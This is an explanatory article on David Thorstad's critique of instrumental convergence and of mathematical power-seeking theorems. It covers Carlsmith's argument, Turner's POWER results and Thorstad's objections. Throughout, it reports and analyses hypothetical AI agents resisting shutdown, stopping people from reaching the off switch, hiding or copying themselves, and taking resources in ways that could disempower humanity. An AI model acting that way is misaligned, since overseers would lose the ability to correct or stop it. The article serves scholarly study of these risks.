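# David Thorstad's critique of instrumental convergence and power-seeking theorems

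## The argument Thorstad criticises and the claim it needs

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival or resources, and would therefore pursue them. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The thesis matters in debates about artificial intelligence because it seems to allow predictions about systems whose final goals are still unknown. It is also a main support of the argument from power-seeking, which concludes that misaligned AI systems will seek power over humans and that this will end in a permanent catastrophe. A system is misaligned if it has goals or behaviour that its designers did not intend or that people would not want.

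David Thorstad is a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who writes the blog Reflective Altruism, where he often disputes high estimates of the risks to human survival. He holds that the argument from power-seeking depends on a very strong form of instrumental convergence, and that neither informal reasoning nor mathematical theorems have established it.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

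The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early form of the thesis in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives". He argued that advanced AI systems are likely to have certain basic drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom keeps the idea but avoids the word "drive". He points out that nobody has a "drive" to file a tax return, though filing one keeps people out of trouble that would interfere with almost anything else they want.

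The first half of Bostrom's thesis is that some things raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. The second half, which he says follows from the first, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.

Bostrom names five such means. The first is self-preservation: an agent with a goal that concerns the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving, even if it doesn't value survival itself. The second is goal-content integrity, because an agent that lets others change its goal will stop working for the old one. Cognitive enhancement helps an agent make better decisions, technological perfection lets it use its resources more efficiently, and resource acquisition gives it more of them to use. He attaches exceptions to most of these. An agent might alter its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.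 One with reliable expert advice may have little use for more knowledge. An agent that lacks efficient technology, or that arrives after its rivals have taken everything, may not find it worthwhile to seek resources at all.

Bostrom's boldest claims about how many resources an agent would acquire concern the special case of a superintelligence with no serious rival. Extra resources would keep getting easier for such an agent to acquire, for example by sending out space probes that copy themselves, so even a small goal might justify endless expansion. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that it had made 32, and keep gathering resources for the checks, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. This condition matters because an agent that cared about anything besides paperclips might well have a better option.

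### Carlsmith's six premises

Thorstad examines the version of the argument from power-seeking in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans based on models of the world, and whose models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". His premises cover the period up to 2070, and each assumes the ones before it. The labels below are Thorstad's.

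1. Possibility: building APS systems will become feasible, technically and financially.
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment Difficulty: APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, will be much harder to build than ones that would do so and yet look attractive to deploy. (Leans on instrumental convergence.)
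4. Power-Seeking: some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which problems with their objectives lead them to seek power in unintended, high-impact ways, doing perhaps more than $1 trillion of damage between them. (Leans on instrumental convergence.)
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it has permanently disempowered roughly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: this will be an existential catastrophe, which for Carlsmith means, loosely, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures realistically open to civilisation.

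Carlsmith gave the third premise a probability of 40%, assuming the first two are true, and put the chance of the whole scenario at about 5%. In May 2022 he raised the 5% estimate to more than 10%.

One can dispute the argument at several points, for instance by doubting that anyone could build such systems by 2070. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the two marked premises. Defenders support Power-Seeking by saying that power is valuable to agents with many different goals, and Alignment Difficulty by saying that it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. If convergence fails, or holds only in a weak form, both premises lose their usual support.

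### Three claims in place of one

Thorstad splits Bostrom's thesis into its premise and its conclusion, as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow also does, and adds a third claim that the thesis does not contain. In these definitions, "values" means things worth having because they help achieve other goals, such as money or survival.

- Goal Realization: there are several values that would make an agent more likely to realise its final goal, and this holds across a wide range of both goals and situations.
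- Goal Pursuit: there are several values that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: there are several values that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue to such a degree that, if they succeeded, the result would be the permanent and existentially catastrophic disempowerment of humanity.

Later writers often state only the first and call it instrumental convergence. Thorstad cites Leonard Dung, who in 2024 defined the thesis as the claim that certain goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, which leaves open what any agent will do.

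Thorstad illustrates the gap with a bank robbery. Money would help him with many of his goals, so Goal Realization is true of money in his case. Yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Assuming he could get away with it removes the prudential reasons for staying honest, such as fear of prison, and leaves only his other values to stop him.

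The inference fails because an action can be useful for one of an agent's goals, while what the agent does depends on everything it cares about. A defender could try to repair the inference by taking "the agent's final goal" to mean all of the agent's values weighed together. Robbing the bank would then not serve Thorstad's goal, and the counterexample would no longer work. But Goal Realization would no longer be obvious either, since nobody can say that power would serve an agent on balance without knowing what else that agent values. The difficulty is easy to miss in Bostrom's examples because each agent wants only one thing, such as more decimals of pi.

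The same example shows why Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs a separate argument. Most people pursue money, but far fewer do so in ways that seriously harm others, and almost nobody seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks fear of failure only partly explains this, because most people find ruling the world unappealing. Goal Pursuit could therefore be true of power even in a population where nobody wants to be a dictator. To argue that catastrophe would follow, a defender has to show that AI agents would care so little about the consequences that they would accept disempowering humanity to gain power.

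Carlsmith had considered a related objection, that many humans do not seem especially hungry for power, and replied that this has much to do with their circumstances. People have roughly the same abilities as their peers, and laws and social pressure constrain them. Few devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the odds are poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI systems to have modest ambitions simply because people do. But it does not answer Thorstad's bank robbery example, which already assumes an easy opportunity and, unlike picking up a cheque, involves harming others. Carlsmith comes close to Thorstad's point in a footnote on murder, where he suggests that people rarely consider it partly because they disvalue it in itself, so that in most situations it really does not promote their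 objectives. Both therefore accept that an agent's other values can cancel the appeal of power, but they differ over how far anyone can count on AI systems to have such values.

### "Some" systems or "a wide range" of agents

Thorstad says the argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit to support its last two premises. This is hard to dispute when it comes to the degree of power-seeking. A system that takes some extra computing time has sought power without disempowering anybody, and Carlsmith accepts that some misaligned power-seeking is fairly harmless.

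The phrase "a wide range of intelligent agents" comes from the discussion of Bostrom, whereas Carlsmith's fourth premise and Thorstad's restatement of it refer only to "some" systems. A critic who shows that most agents would leave humanity alone has therefore not refuted the fourth premise. Suppose that developers deploy 100 separately trained systems, each with an independent 1% chance of seeking power on a catastrophic scale. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is false of this population, because no system in it is likely to behave that way. Yet the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real systems share methods and data, so their failures would tend to occur together, which would make the true figure lower.

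The third premise requires power-seeking to arise across a wide range of designs, because if only a few odd designs led to it, developers could avoid the problem by choosing almost any other. But the power-seeking can be on any scale, as long as it is unintended. The version of instrumental convergence that Carlsmith defends is similarly mild. It predicts that a misaligned APS system that plans in pursuit of problematic objectives would, in general and by default, seek power in unintended ways on at least some physically possible inputs. He calls this an empirical claim and allows that training might produce exceptions.

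So Carlsmith's argument requires breadth at one point and degree at another, while Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires both of the same agents, which is more than the argument needs. The fifth premise loosens the requirement further because it counts power-seeking in aggregate. Many systems that each took a moderate amount of power might together leave people with very little, even if none of them sought that outcome. Thorstad's definition could perhaps cover such a case if "degree" means the combined degree of all the agents, but his remarks about how few people want to rule the world concern individuals.

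The weaker reading, "some", makes the fourth premise easier to defend but the fifth harder. If only a few systems seek power on a large scale, other people and the AI systems that still work as intended may be able to stop them. Carlsmith answers that safer systems may be more expensive or less capable, which would put cautious developers at a disadvantage against reckless ones, but this is a claim about competition and does not depend on instrumental convergence.

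The argument also depends on how likely each system is to try to seize power. If that chance were one in a million rather than 1%, there would be only about a one in ten thousand chance that any of the same 100 systems would try. A general thesis about the usefulness of power does not establish which figure is closer to the truth. Thorstad asks for too much when he asks for a claim about a wide range of agents, but his complaint that usefulness alone is not enough to support the conclusion about catastrophe also applies to the smaller claim. Anyone defending that claim has to say something about which systems people will build and how they will train them.

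### From blog posts to papers

Thorstad developed these objections in 2023 in a blog series called "Exaggerating the risks". Part 6 introduced Carlsmith's report, Part 7 dealt with instrumental convergence, and Part 8, dated 3 June 2023, finished the discussion. He addressed the mathematical arguments later, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), a working paper that the Global Priorities Institute issued in November 2024. The paper already has the three claims in their present wording. It raises five challenges to theorems meant to prove that AI agents would seek power, and applies them to two results, one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) and one by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). Thorstad planned a blog series on the paper for 2025, including some material he expected journal referees to cut.

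In an online comment, Thorstad recalls that an editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected his paper on the theorems because the arguments it criticised were too weak, some of them "silly napkin-math", and a published rebuttal might make them look respectable. In the same comment, he says that he does not put personal probabilities in academic papers, and that when he describes arguments as inconclusive, he means to let readers judge how badly they fare. His conclusion that nobody has established Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is therefore not an estimate of how likely it is.

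The 2026 paper substantially reworks Thorstad's critique. It reduces the five challenges to three and adds a discussion of the argument from misalignment, an informal route to the same conclusion. Thorstad concentrates on the result by Turner and colleagues because most later theorems build on their model. He leaves out Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem, which he criticises in a longer version available on request.

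## What the power-seeking theorems prove

A power-seeking theorem is a mathematical result meant to show that many kinds of agent would seek power, keep options open or avoid shutdown. The earliest is about an agent that gathers resources from different parts of the universe. Most later ones are about an agent that moves through a network of states, and about how many goals it would achieve best by keeping its options open.

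### Taking resources from a region

In their workshop paper *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model the universe as a finite number of regions. At every time step, the agent chooses an action in each region and divides its resources among the regions. Resources can be energy, matter or technology, and having more of them makes more actions possible. The agent assigns a utility to the state of each region, adds these up, and follows the strategy that gives the highest total at the end.

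The theorems concern a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that gives back the resources it uses and also yields new ones. The example given is solar panels, which give back the energy used to make them.

Suppose first that the agent is indifferent to a region, so that nothing that happens there changes its utility. If a cheap lunch there is compatible with an optimal strategy elsewhere, then at least one optimal strategy takes new resources from the region. Taking them doesn't lower the agent's utility, but it might not raise it either, so leaving the region alone could also be optimal. The second theorem shows that if the resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes some.

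The third theorem extends this to a region the agent cares about. Let c be the difference in the agent's utility between the best and worst states the region could be in. Whatever the agent does there, it can lose at most c. So if the region's resources would raise the agent's utility elsewhere by more than c, every optimal strategy takes some of them. Suppose the agent can reach a utility of 100 elsewhere without these resources, and c is 5. If the resources would let it reach 106, it will take some. If they would only let it reach 104, the theorem doesn't apply, and whether the agent takes any depends on how much damage that would do.

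These results guarantee only that the agent takes something at some point. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate more thorough stripping with a toy example, the Bit Universe. Each region contains the same number of bits, and each bit is a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, but this permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives some regions more weight than others.

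In a region with zero weight, the agent burns every bit or all but one, as long as there are enough 0s elsewhere for it to improve. In a region with positive weight, it leaves at most one 0, because with two it could burn one to change the other. It may even burn 1s in a region of low weight to make 1s in a region of higher weight. So caring about a region changes what the agent does there, but doesn't make the agent leave it as it was.

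Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that people living in such a region would probably not get what they want. This relies on the further assumption that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. They also acknowledge that their agent is unrealistically good at finding the best strategy and stands outside the universe it acts on, which makes self-preservation awkward to model.

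### States, rewards and POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. A reward function R gives the reward for every state, and a policy specifies which action the agent takes in every state. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count, and an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so at γ = 0.5 a reward of 8 three steps away counts as 1.

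A visit distribution lists how often a policy will take the agent to each state, with later visits discounted in the same way. At γ = 0.5, an agent that stays in one state forever makes 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 discounted visits to it. The policy's value is the sum, over all states, of each state's discounted visits times its reward. The visits don't depend on the rewards, so the set of visit distributions available from a state describes the agent's options there, whatever its goal.

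Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it as follows:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V∗(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V∗(s, γ) is the value of the best policy starting from state s, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

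Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay in a state or move permanently to one other, the first state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. These figures depend on the probability distribution. Under a distribution that always rewards only shutdown, the shutdown state would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a result that didn't depend on choosing one distribution.

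### Copies, orbits and "most"

The theorems start from a comparison of the options available from different states. One state's options contain a copy of another's if, after swapping the names of some pairs of states, every visit distribution available from the second state is also available from the first. In the main example, the agent can enter a room on the left or a room on the right, each with a lower and an upper state. In the left room the agent can stay in the lower state but must leave the upper one immediately, while in the right room it can stay in either. Everything the agent can do from the lower left state therefore has a counterpart from the lower right state, but the reverse is not true.

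The second idea is the orbit of a reward function, the set of all reward functions obtained by reassigning its rewards among the states. "Most" reward functions favour one option over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first as favour the second. Ties don't count for either side, and "most" can mean exactly half. Thorstad gives the same definition in words, but his formula has a strict inequality, which would require a majority and make the theorems false. For example, if every state has the same reward, the orbit has only one member and it favours neither option, so the count is 0 for both and the strict inequality fails.

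Turner and colleagues prove two theorems about options that hold at every discount rate:

- More options, more POWER: if the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER in the "most" sense. Here the count is over reassignments of a whole probability distribution of reward functions.
- Keeping options open tends to be optimal: suppose that the options after one action contain a copy of those after another, and that the agent can reach the states that follow only by taking one of these two actions. Then most reward functions favour the first action.

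The proofs rely on swapping rewards. If any reward function favours the smaller set of options, swapping its rewards in the same way as the options' names gives a reward function that favours the larger set. Two different reward functions never turn into the same one, so at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

The theorems treat POWER and optimal behaviour separately because the action that seeks the most POWER is not always optimal. For example, on a one-way street with four places to stop, an agent that cares only about where it ends up keeps the most options open by waiting at the first place, so waiting there seeks the most POWER. But if the four places have different rewards, the first place is the best in only a quarter of the possible arrangements of those rewards, and in the rest the agent should drive on.

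### Shutdown under long-run average reward

Turner and colleagues say that environments rarely have the exact symmetries these two theorems require. Their shutdown results concern an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, so rewards collected along the way don't matter. They prove that, for any given state, such an agent does best under most reward functions by ending up elsewhere, provided there is another state where it can stay. Since an agent can't leave shutdown, it can end up elsewhere only if it never enters shutdown.

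A small example shows how the count works. From the start, the agent can shut down, or it can enter a room with two states, A and B, and stay in either. The start itself doesn't affect the long-run average. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the other states:

| Shutdown | A | B | Best place to end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Room (A) |
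| 1 | 3 | 2 | Room (A) |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Room (B) |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Room (B) |

Shutdown is best in two cases and the room in four. In each case that favours shutdown, swapping shutdown's reward of 3 with the reward of A or B produces a case that favours the room. The room is best more often because it contains two of the three places where the highest reward could fall, not because the agent has any special dislike of shutdown.

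The count gives a probability of two in three only if all six assignments are equally likely. Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to choose a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad describes the tendency to avoid shutdown in their main example as holding at every discount rate, but they prove it only for average reward. Discounting can reverse which choice is better for more reward functions. Suppose that the agent has to pass through two corridor states to reach the room, and that every state has a reward of 1 except one, which has a reward of 0. If the 0 is on shutdown, the room is better. If it is on either corridor state, shutdown is better because the agent avoids a step without reward. If it is anywhere else, the two choices tie. At any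 discount rate between 0 and 1, shutdown is therefore better for two placements of the 0 and the room for only one. Under average reward, the corridor makes no difference, so the room is better for one placement and shutdown for none.

### How widely the conditions hold

Critics have said that the theorems generally do not apply when transitions are random, may fail when the network contains cycles, and do not apply when the agent can reverse an action. The paper only partly supports each objection.

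The definitions allow random transitions, but a copy has to match the probabilities exactly. Suppose that in a version of Pac-Man the ghosts move at random and the "game over" screen shows where they all ended up. Once the player has died, the game is certain to stay on one particular screen. A living player has no plan that is certain to lead to any particular screen, so the living player's options contain no copy of the dead player's. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to satisfy.

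The theorems can also apply when there are cycles, as in the left room of their example. But a cycle can only match another cycle in which the agent divides its time in the same way. If one action leads to a loop between two states and another leads to a thousand separate places to stop, neither set of options contains a copy of the other, so the theorems don't rank them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds a related limit in a more abstract framework. He concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but that the claim may be of little use for prediction because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power.

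The objection about reversible actions is right about many everyday moves. If two states lead to each other in a single step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For a patient agent with γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01, so a step it can easily undo makes almost no difference to its power. But shutdown is irreversible by definition, and the result about average reward holds even if the agent can reverse all its other moves, so the objection does little to weaken the shutdown result.

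### Imperfect agents and trained agents

All these results assume a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and an optimal policy. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the optimality assumption and consider any procedure whose choices depend on adjustable settings, such as a reward function. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the settings that lead to the first set produces settings that lead to the second.

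Turner and Tadepalli prove that if every setting favouring the first set has n rearrangements that favour the second, and no two settings share a rearrangement, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings favour the second set as the first. The 2021 paper guaranteed only that at least as many settings would favour the larger set as the smaller. In the six-way example n is 2, which gives the count of four to two. The result also covers an agent that learns the rewards by trial and error and one that always picks the worst outcome. It doesn't cover an agent that makes the same choice whatever its settings.

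Turner and Tadepalli apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a player explores a temple full of traps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent rewarded for the screen it ends on will leave the room under most reward functions. The learning algorithm DQN couldn't leave the room under any of the reward functions they considered, so changing the reward couldn't retarget it. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better algorithms will be more retargetable because they can reach more outcomes.

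The result depends on whether rewards attach to outcomes or to actions. Suppose climbing down is the only one of the player's five actions that avoids death. If rewards attach to outcomes, most reward functions favour climbing down because it keeps the player alive. If they attach to the actions themselves, most reward functions favour one of the other four actions.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, study agents whose goals have already been narrowed down by training. They assume that the agent learns a reward function at random from all those for which its behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent could have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end.

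They then put the agent in a new situation from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. Its training doesn't constrain the rewards there, so they can be rearranged freely. If the agent can visit n other states repeatedly, then at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals that favour either shutting down or avoiding shutdown lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

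Part of this comes from how Krakovna and Kramar model shutdown. In the 2021 paper, an agent that shuts down goes on collecting the reward for that state forever, whereas in their model it collects the reward only once. A patient agent might therefore keep running to collect a reward of 1 many times rather than shut down for a single reward of 3. They also assume that no reward is negative, so continuing never lowers the agent's total reward. If there were penalties, the agent might prefer to shut down. They say future work should relax or test these assumptions, along with the random choice of goal and the complete break from training.

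### The conjecture about resources

The theorems in the 2021 paper are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. In their discussion, Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents. They don't prove this, and their model has only one agent, so it can't show harm to others. They write that they don't yet understand formally whether, when or why seeking POWER would disempower others, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner and Tadepalli likewise present it as speculation that advanced agents would take power from humanity.

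The model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares includes resources, and they prove that an agent in it will take those resources under certain conditions. But the model represents other agents only as part of a region whose responses the agent can predict. For a region the agent cares about, the theorem applies only if the gain elsewhere is greater than c, and it does not determine how large c would be for the region where people live.

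## Thorstad's objections to the theorems

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad challenges the step from the theorems to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim about catastrophic power-seeking that he thinks the argument needs. He does not challenge the proofs themselves. He calls his three objections premise shifting, threat durability and motivational inertness.

### Premise shifting

Thorstad thinks the theorems support a different claim, which he calls Shutdown Avoidance: if achieving an AI agent's goals would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity, the agent will probably resist attempts to shut it down. This claim would help answer the objection that people could simply switch off a dangerous system, but it assumes that the system has dangerous goals.

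The result that Turner and colleagues prove has no such condition and covers every reward function, including harmless ones. Thorstad added the condition himself. He has some grounds for it, because they discuss shutdown in connection with an agent that has begun to misbehave. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) also infers that because most agent goals conflict with human ones, an agent would very probably resist correction. A conflict can be minor, though. If an agent wants to keep sorting parcels when its owner wants to turn it off, the two are in conflict, but achieving the agent's goal would not disempower humanity.

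Without the condition, avoiding shutdown could itself make an agent dangerous. Suppose an agent wants only to tend a greenhouse. It can't do that once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from reaching the switch. Thorstad allows that this would lead to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if agents thought they had to fully disempower humanity to prevent shutdown, but nobody has proved that they would think so. An agent might find it easier to hide, to copy itself elsewhere, or to be so useful that nobody wants to turn it off. In the main example, shutdown is also just a state the agent can choose to enter, so it can avoid shutdown without resisting anyone.

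Turner and colleagues also conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad considers two arguments for this. One is that agents have reason to keep their options open, since resources create options and people might take options away. Drawing on Gallow, he replies that disempowering people could also close off options, because it might leave fewer agents to interact with. He adds that an agent could value its options, as people do, without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.

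The other way depends on the meaning of "power". In the theorems, power is the ability to achieve goals, which an agent could want in order to benefit humanity or save the whales. In the 2024 paper, Thorstad compares this with three senses of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes. AI agents dominate humans if they hold illegitimate power over them, incapacitate humans if they take away people's power to build a flourishing life, and disenfranchise humans if they take away people's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. None of these follows from the theorems. An agent that regards shutdown as the best outcome could even seek power, in the theorems' sense, by shutting itself down.

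This last example works only if POWER is calculated from that agent's goal alone. POWER normally averages over many goals, and seeking it isn't always best for the agent, as in the one-way street example. The claim that agents tend to seek POWER is therefore less trivial than Thorstad suggests.

Defenders can reply that the broad kind of power leads to the harmful kind when resources are scarce. Tarsney counts resources among the things that clearly increase an agent's power to achieve its goals, and people need many of the same resources. A well-intentioned agent that took every important decision out of human hands to make people healthier would still disenfranchise them, even if it left them able to flourish. But Bales argues that many forms of disempowerment would not be existential catastrophes, so defenders still need an argument about how much people would lose.

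Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which an agent plays games alongside a human. Power in these experiments is roughly how much a player's actions can affect what that player later observes. Agents that minimised the human's power behaved as adversaries, and agents that maximised it were helpful. But these agents targeted the human's power, so the experiments don't show what happens to people when an agent seeks power for itself. The objection therefore succeeds against the theorems as they stand, although Thorstad's version of the shutdown claim is narrower than the one the theorems support.

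### The Dreamland problem

A threat is durable, in Thorstad's sense, if designers can't easily fix it. To test whether the theorems identify a durable threat, he replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room of the original example. Most reward functions then favour entering Dreamland, at every discount rate.

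In a small version of the example, Dreamland has three states where the agent can stay, and the alternative is a room with two. The agent maximises its long-run average reward, and the five states have different rewards. The highest reward is in Dreamland in 72 of the 120 possible orderings, or three fifths. If a single shutdown state replaced Dreamland, shutdown would be best in only a third of the orderings.

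Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers could remove the threat by telling agents about Dreamland. If they say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the dream states are and value them about equally, they are no longer relying on the number of states, so they can't infer that agents will avoid shutdown because it is only one state among many. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this second answer.

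Turner responds to a similar worry in a blog post, *MDPs are not subjective*. The worry is that anyone could reverse the theorems' conclusion by describing a single outcome as a million outcomes that merely look alike. Turner says he used to believe this but now thinks it is wrong, because the way the agent encodes states and actions, together with the dynamics of the task, determines the correct model. In Pac-Man, for example, it is false as a matter of fact about the encoding that being caught by the red ghost leads to 5 googolplex different end states. Turner adds that if it were true, and reward functions could tell those states apart, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately.

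This answers the worry about descriptions, but Thorstad proposes changing the agent's environment. On Turner's view, optimal policies would then tend to enter Dreamland, so Turner has to accept the first half of the dilemma.

This doesn't give designers an easy fix, because Dreamland would have to offer about as many places to stay as the rest of the agent's world. With three dream states and 1,000 places outside, the highest reward would be in Dreamland only about 0.3% of the time. Adding more internal processes might not help, because an agent that can count sheep in Dreamland can probably count them outside too. Developers would also have a commercial reason to train the agent to stay out of Dreamland, since an agent that went straight there would do no work, and this training would favour goals that Dreamland doesn't satisfy.

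The second half of the dilemma is the stronger objection. An agent's encoding may distinguish thousands of outcomes that the agent values equally, so the number of states can be a poor guide to what it will do. A defender could instead count the kinds of outcome that matter to the agent. If the three dream states always have the same value and the two states in the room have different ones, Dreamland is best in a third of the orderings, just as a single shutdown state would be. This preserves the style of argument, but it requires an assumption about what the agent cares about, which the theorems don't provide.

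### Motivational inertness

Thorstad objects that counts of reassigned rewards do not motivate an agent, since it acts on the values it has and not on other arrangements of them. He imagines an agent in the original example that assigns 3 to shutdown, 0 to the starting state, 0, 2 and 2 to the three states in the left room, and 0, 1 and 1 to the three in the right room. This agent prefers to shut down. Swapping the 3 with the final 1 would make it prefer the right room, and swapping the 3 with the first 2 would make it prefer the left.

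These eight values have 1,680 distinct arrangements. In 321 of them, or about 19%, shutdown is the single best place to end up for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. But the agent Thorstad describes will still shut down.

Thorstad describes the theorems as counting involutions, which swap some pairs of states and leave the rest alone. An orbit actually contains every reassignment, and this can change the count. In the earlier example, shutdown has a reward of 3 and the two states in the room have rewards of 2 and 1. Involutions produce only four of the six possible orderings, two favouring shutdown and two favouring the room. The other two orderings, which move all three rewards, both favour the room, so four of the six favour it overall. The slip doesn't affect his objection, which applies to any reassignment.

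In the 2024 paper, Thorstad also considers an agent that is unsure what its rewards are. Such an agent already accounts for this uncertainty when it works out which action is best, so the count gives it no reason to act differently.

He therefore suggests that the count is about agents that might easily have existed instead. On this reading, an agent that wants to shut down is lucky, because slightly different training would have given it one of the more numerous arrangements that favour staying on. Thorstad answers with an example about himself. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding the options of blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 cuts the share of arrangements in which helping her comes out best from half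 to a quarter, but it doesn't make him any more likely to harm her.

The best reply is that the theorems are about which agents a training process selects. In a passage Thorstad quotes, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent. If so, most settings might produce power-seeking agents, even though each agent acts only on its own goals. This answers the charge that the counts have nothing to do with behaviour, but it doesn't establish how likely each setting is.

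Treating all reassignments alike is also unrealistic because designers reward features they can observe, such as the number of dots eaten in Pac-Man. Most ways of shuffling rewards among individual screens follow no rule anyone would think to write down.

Krakovna and Kramar come closer to describing a real training process, but they let the rewards in a new situation vary freely. The old-lady example gives reason to doubt this kind of assumption, since a person who has learned not to steal from friends doesn't decide at random how to treat a stranger.

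The example has limits. Thorstad's upbringing gave him values that count against robbery, but it is disputed whether training would do the same for an AI system. He thinks a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, but the agent could reach that conclusion and not care. The example also concerns someone who has a view about robbing old ladies, whereas the usual worry is about agents that are indifferent. A collector who cared only about stamps would place no value on the robbery itself but could use the money. The example therefore shows that having many harmful options doesn't make harm likely, but not that an indifferent agent would be harmless.

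### The 2024 challenges and the resource theorems

In the working paper, Thorstad raises three further challenges. The first, which he calls the wise fool problem, is that the AI agents in many arguments are clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand or respond to the reasons against doing so. The second is designer neutrality, the practice of assuming almost nothing about the people who build the system. The third is amorality, a lack of moral understanding or motivation in the agents that the theorems describe. The 2026 paper has no separate headings for these challenges, but much of what he says under designer neutrality and amorality reappears in its discussion of inertness.

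The wise fool problem is the least convincing of the three as an objection to the mathematics. A reward function can rank outcomes in any way, including by how well people fare, so a simple model can describe an agent with sophisticated values. But the model cannot easily describe an agent that cares how an outcome came about, unless its states record that history.

All three challenges apply to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose agent takes resources from a region when the gain elsewhere is large enough. Thorstad finds their results about indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising, since he himself grinds coffee beans every morning with little care for their welfare. He finds the result about a region the agent cares about more interesting because it involves a trade-off. But moving some resources between regions is often reasonable. To show a threat to humanity, he argues, the result would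 have to support what he calls Catastrophic Tradeoff Likelihood, the claim that any superintelligent agent is likely to meet an option that benefits other regions by draining enough resources from the region where people live to disempower humanity permanently, and that seems to the agent better than the alternative.

Thorstad says this would be a claim about trade-offs, so it would not depend on instrumental convergence. Philosophers have long discussed how to block terrible trade-offs, for example with moral rules that no amount of benefit can override, extra weight for whoever is worst off, or an upper limit on utility. An agent as clever as the theorems assume could adopt such devices, and he asks why the model leaves them out. A defender can answer that philosophers have worked out how an agent should behave, but not how to build one that behaves that way.

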